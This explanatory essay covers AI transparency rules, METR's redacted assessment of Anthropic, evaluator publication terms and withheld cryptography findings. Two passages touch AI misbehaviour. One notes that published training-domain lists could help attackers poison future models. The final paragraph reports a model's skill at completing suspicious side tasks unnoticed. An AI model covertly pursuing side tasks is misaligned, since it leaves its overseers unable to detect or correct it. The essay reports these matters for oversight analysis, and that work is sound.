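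| Public | A summary of the training content, including major datasets and the most heavily used web domains | A high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners, rough size, collection dates, cleaning and any synthetic data |
| For authorities | On request, the architecture, main training steps, design choices, data curation and computing power; for the most capable models, safety reports too | Nothing further |
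| Start date | Duties from August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. European authorities must protect trade secrets in the information they receive. The code encourages companies to publish some of the same information but doesn't require it.

Neither law makes a developer publish its learning rate, reinforcement-learning algorithm or scaling laws, and the EU keeps such details confidential. They would mainly help well-resourced labs, which can learn little about method from the public summaries. The EU's public list of web domains is one of the few details that could help an attacker with no computing power, who might use it to plant text in a future model's training data, though many of the largest sites are easy to guess.

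Copyright holders benefit most from both summaries, but xAI sued California shortly before AB 2013 took effect, arguing that the law would force it to give trade secrets to competitors.

### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a demanding test of supervised access, METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

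Anthropic removed most of the key evidence under an agreement that let it redact anything not already public. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

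Anthropic defended the redactions on 4 December, when it refused to give the unredacted report to a House of Commons committee. In the letter of refusal, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, repeated the company's earlier reason, that the material could help other developers, and added that it was commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and gave no reason involving malicious actors. The committee would not use the material to train a model, so the refusal makes sense only if Anthropic feared that the information would spread further.

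METR's earlier projects had gone more smoothly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied private information, and METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It made a similar statement about its August inquiry at OpenAI. The November assessment was probably harder because of its subject. Evidence of why a lab's research is speeding up is hard to separate from the know-how that speeds it up, and METR found some of the November redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

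Some of what a developer leaves out, however, would not help anyone build a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had accelerated 1.97-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rival can't work out a training method from the number 1.97, so Anthropic could have published its uncertainty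 without revealing how it trains its models.

Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR read all five passages and broadly accepted the labels, although one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. An evaluator with this kind of access can check whether a company is citing public safety to protect commercial secrets, and METR did not find that Anthropic was.

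### Who decides what evaluators may publish?

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The report, summarised in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relied on two people who knew about the talks. The companies worried most about evaluators working inside a lab, who might take its secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having lab staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two labs at once.

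Both companies had promised evaluators considerable freedom only weeks earlier. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. According to Reuters' sources, both labs still wanted strict control as late as 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

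Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

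Barring evaluators from working at more than one lab would reduce leaks, but it would also prevent comparisons like METR's report on four companies and make evaluators more dependent on a single client.

The concern about training information was again that it would help a rival lab. Two days after Reuters published its story, Anthropic explained more fully why it can't share everything publicly. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its information could be useful to malicious actors and that some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

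### The cryptographic weaknesses

Attackers were the main concern in a different case that December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. To give defenders time to act, they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

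Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July with similar research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish them without giving anyone a way to break one.

An attack on cryptography can be much easier to use than a training method. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the full attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours. Anyone who receives the code can check that it recovers secret keys and signs messages. A criminal with comparable code for a system in use would need no training data, no machine-learning engineers and perhaps only one computer, whereas one with a frontier lab's pretraining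 recipe would still have to build the model and then find a harmful use for it. Some cryptographic results are harder to use, and Green notes that even checking a subtler improvement, like the one against AES, can require human experts.

Secrecy about a cryptographic weakness can also end once people have replaced the vulnerable systems, because the information then loses most of its value to attackers. No similar step makes a training method harmless, so a lab that withholds one for safety has no obvious time to publish it.

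Security expert Bruce Schneier argued that the companies should disclose the December findings. He thought other researchers would probably reproduce them soon with unrestricted AI, if they hadn't already, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic tighten control of their most powerful models and won't publish their cryptography research methods"), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, agreed that others might be able to reproduce the findings but thought temporary secrecy would give defenders time.

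Suppose attackers would need three months to rediscover a weakness. An organisation that can replace its cryptography in two months is safe if the finding stays secret, but vulnerable for two months if the companies publish it immediately. One that needs seven months is vulnerable for four months with secrecy and seven without. Secrecy helps both, even though it lasts only three months. Sullivan's argument is stronger here because defenders can switch to the new standards without seeing the attack. Schneier's would be stronger if they needed the details to design a fix or to decide which systems to replace first.

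### Is withholding a training method "security by obscurity"?

Hall and colleagues object to "security by obscurity", or relying on secrecy as the main defence, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it. Publishing the flaw also lets other designers avoid the same mistake. But Hall and colleagues cite Schneier himself as saying that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly.

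The criticism applies to a developer that hides weak data filters instead of improving them, but much less to one that withholds an efficient optimiser. The second developer is trying to stop other people from building models as cheaply, not hiding a flaw that outsiders could help fix, and the secrecy can work until others discover the method themselves. Kerckhoffs's rule for ciphers has no direct equivalent here, because no one can design a training method that only well-meaning people can use.

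The case for outside scrutiny is stronger for a developer's safety tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Outsiders would need the test procedures and results to look for such errors, and a developer can publish those without revealing how it trained the model.
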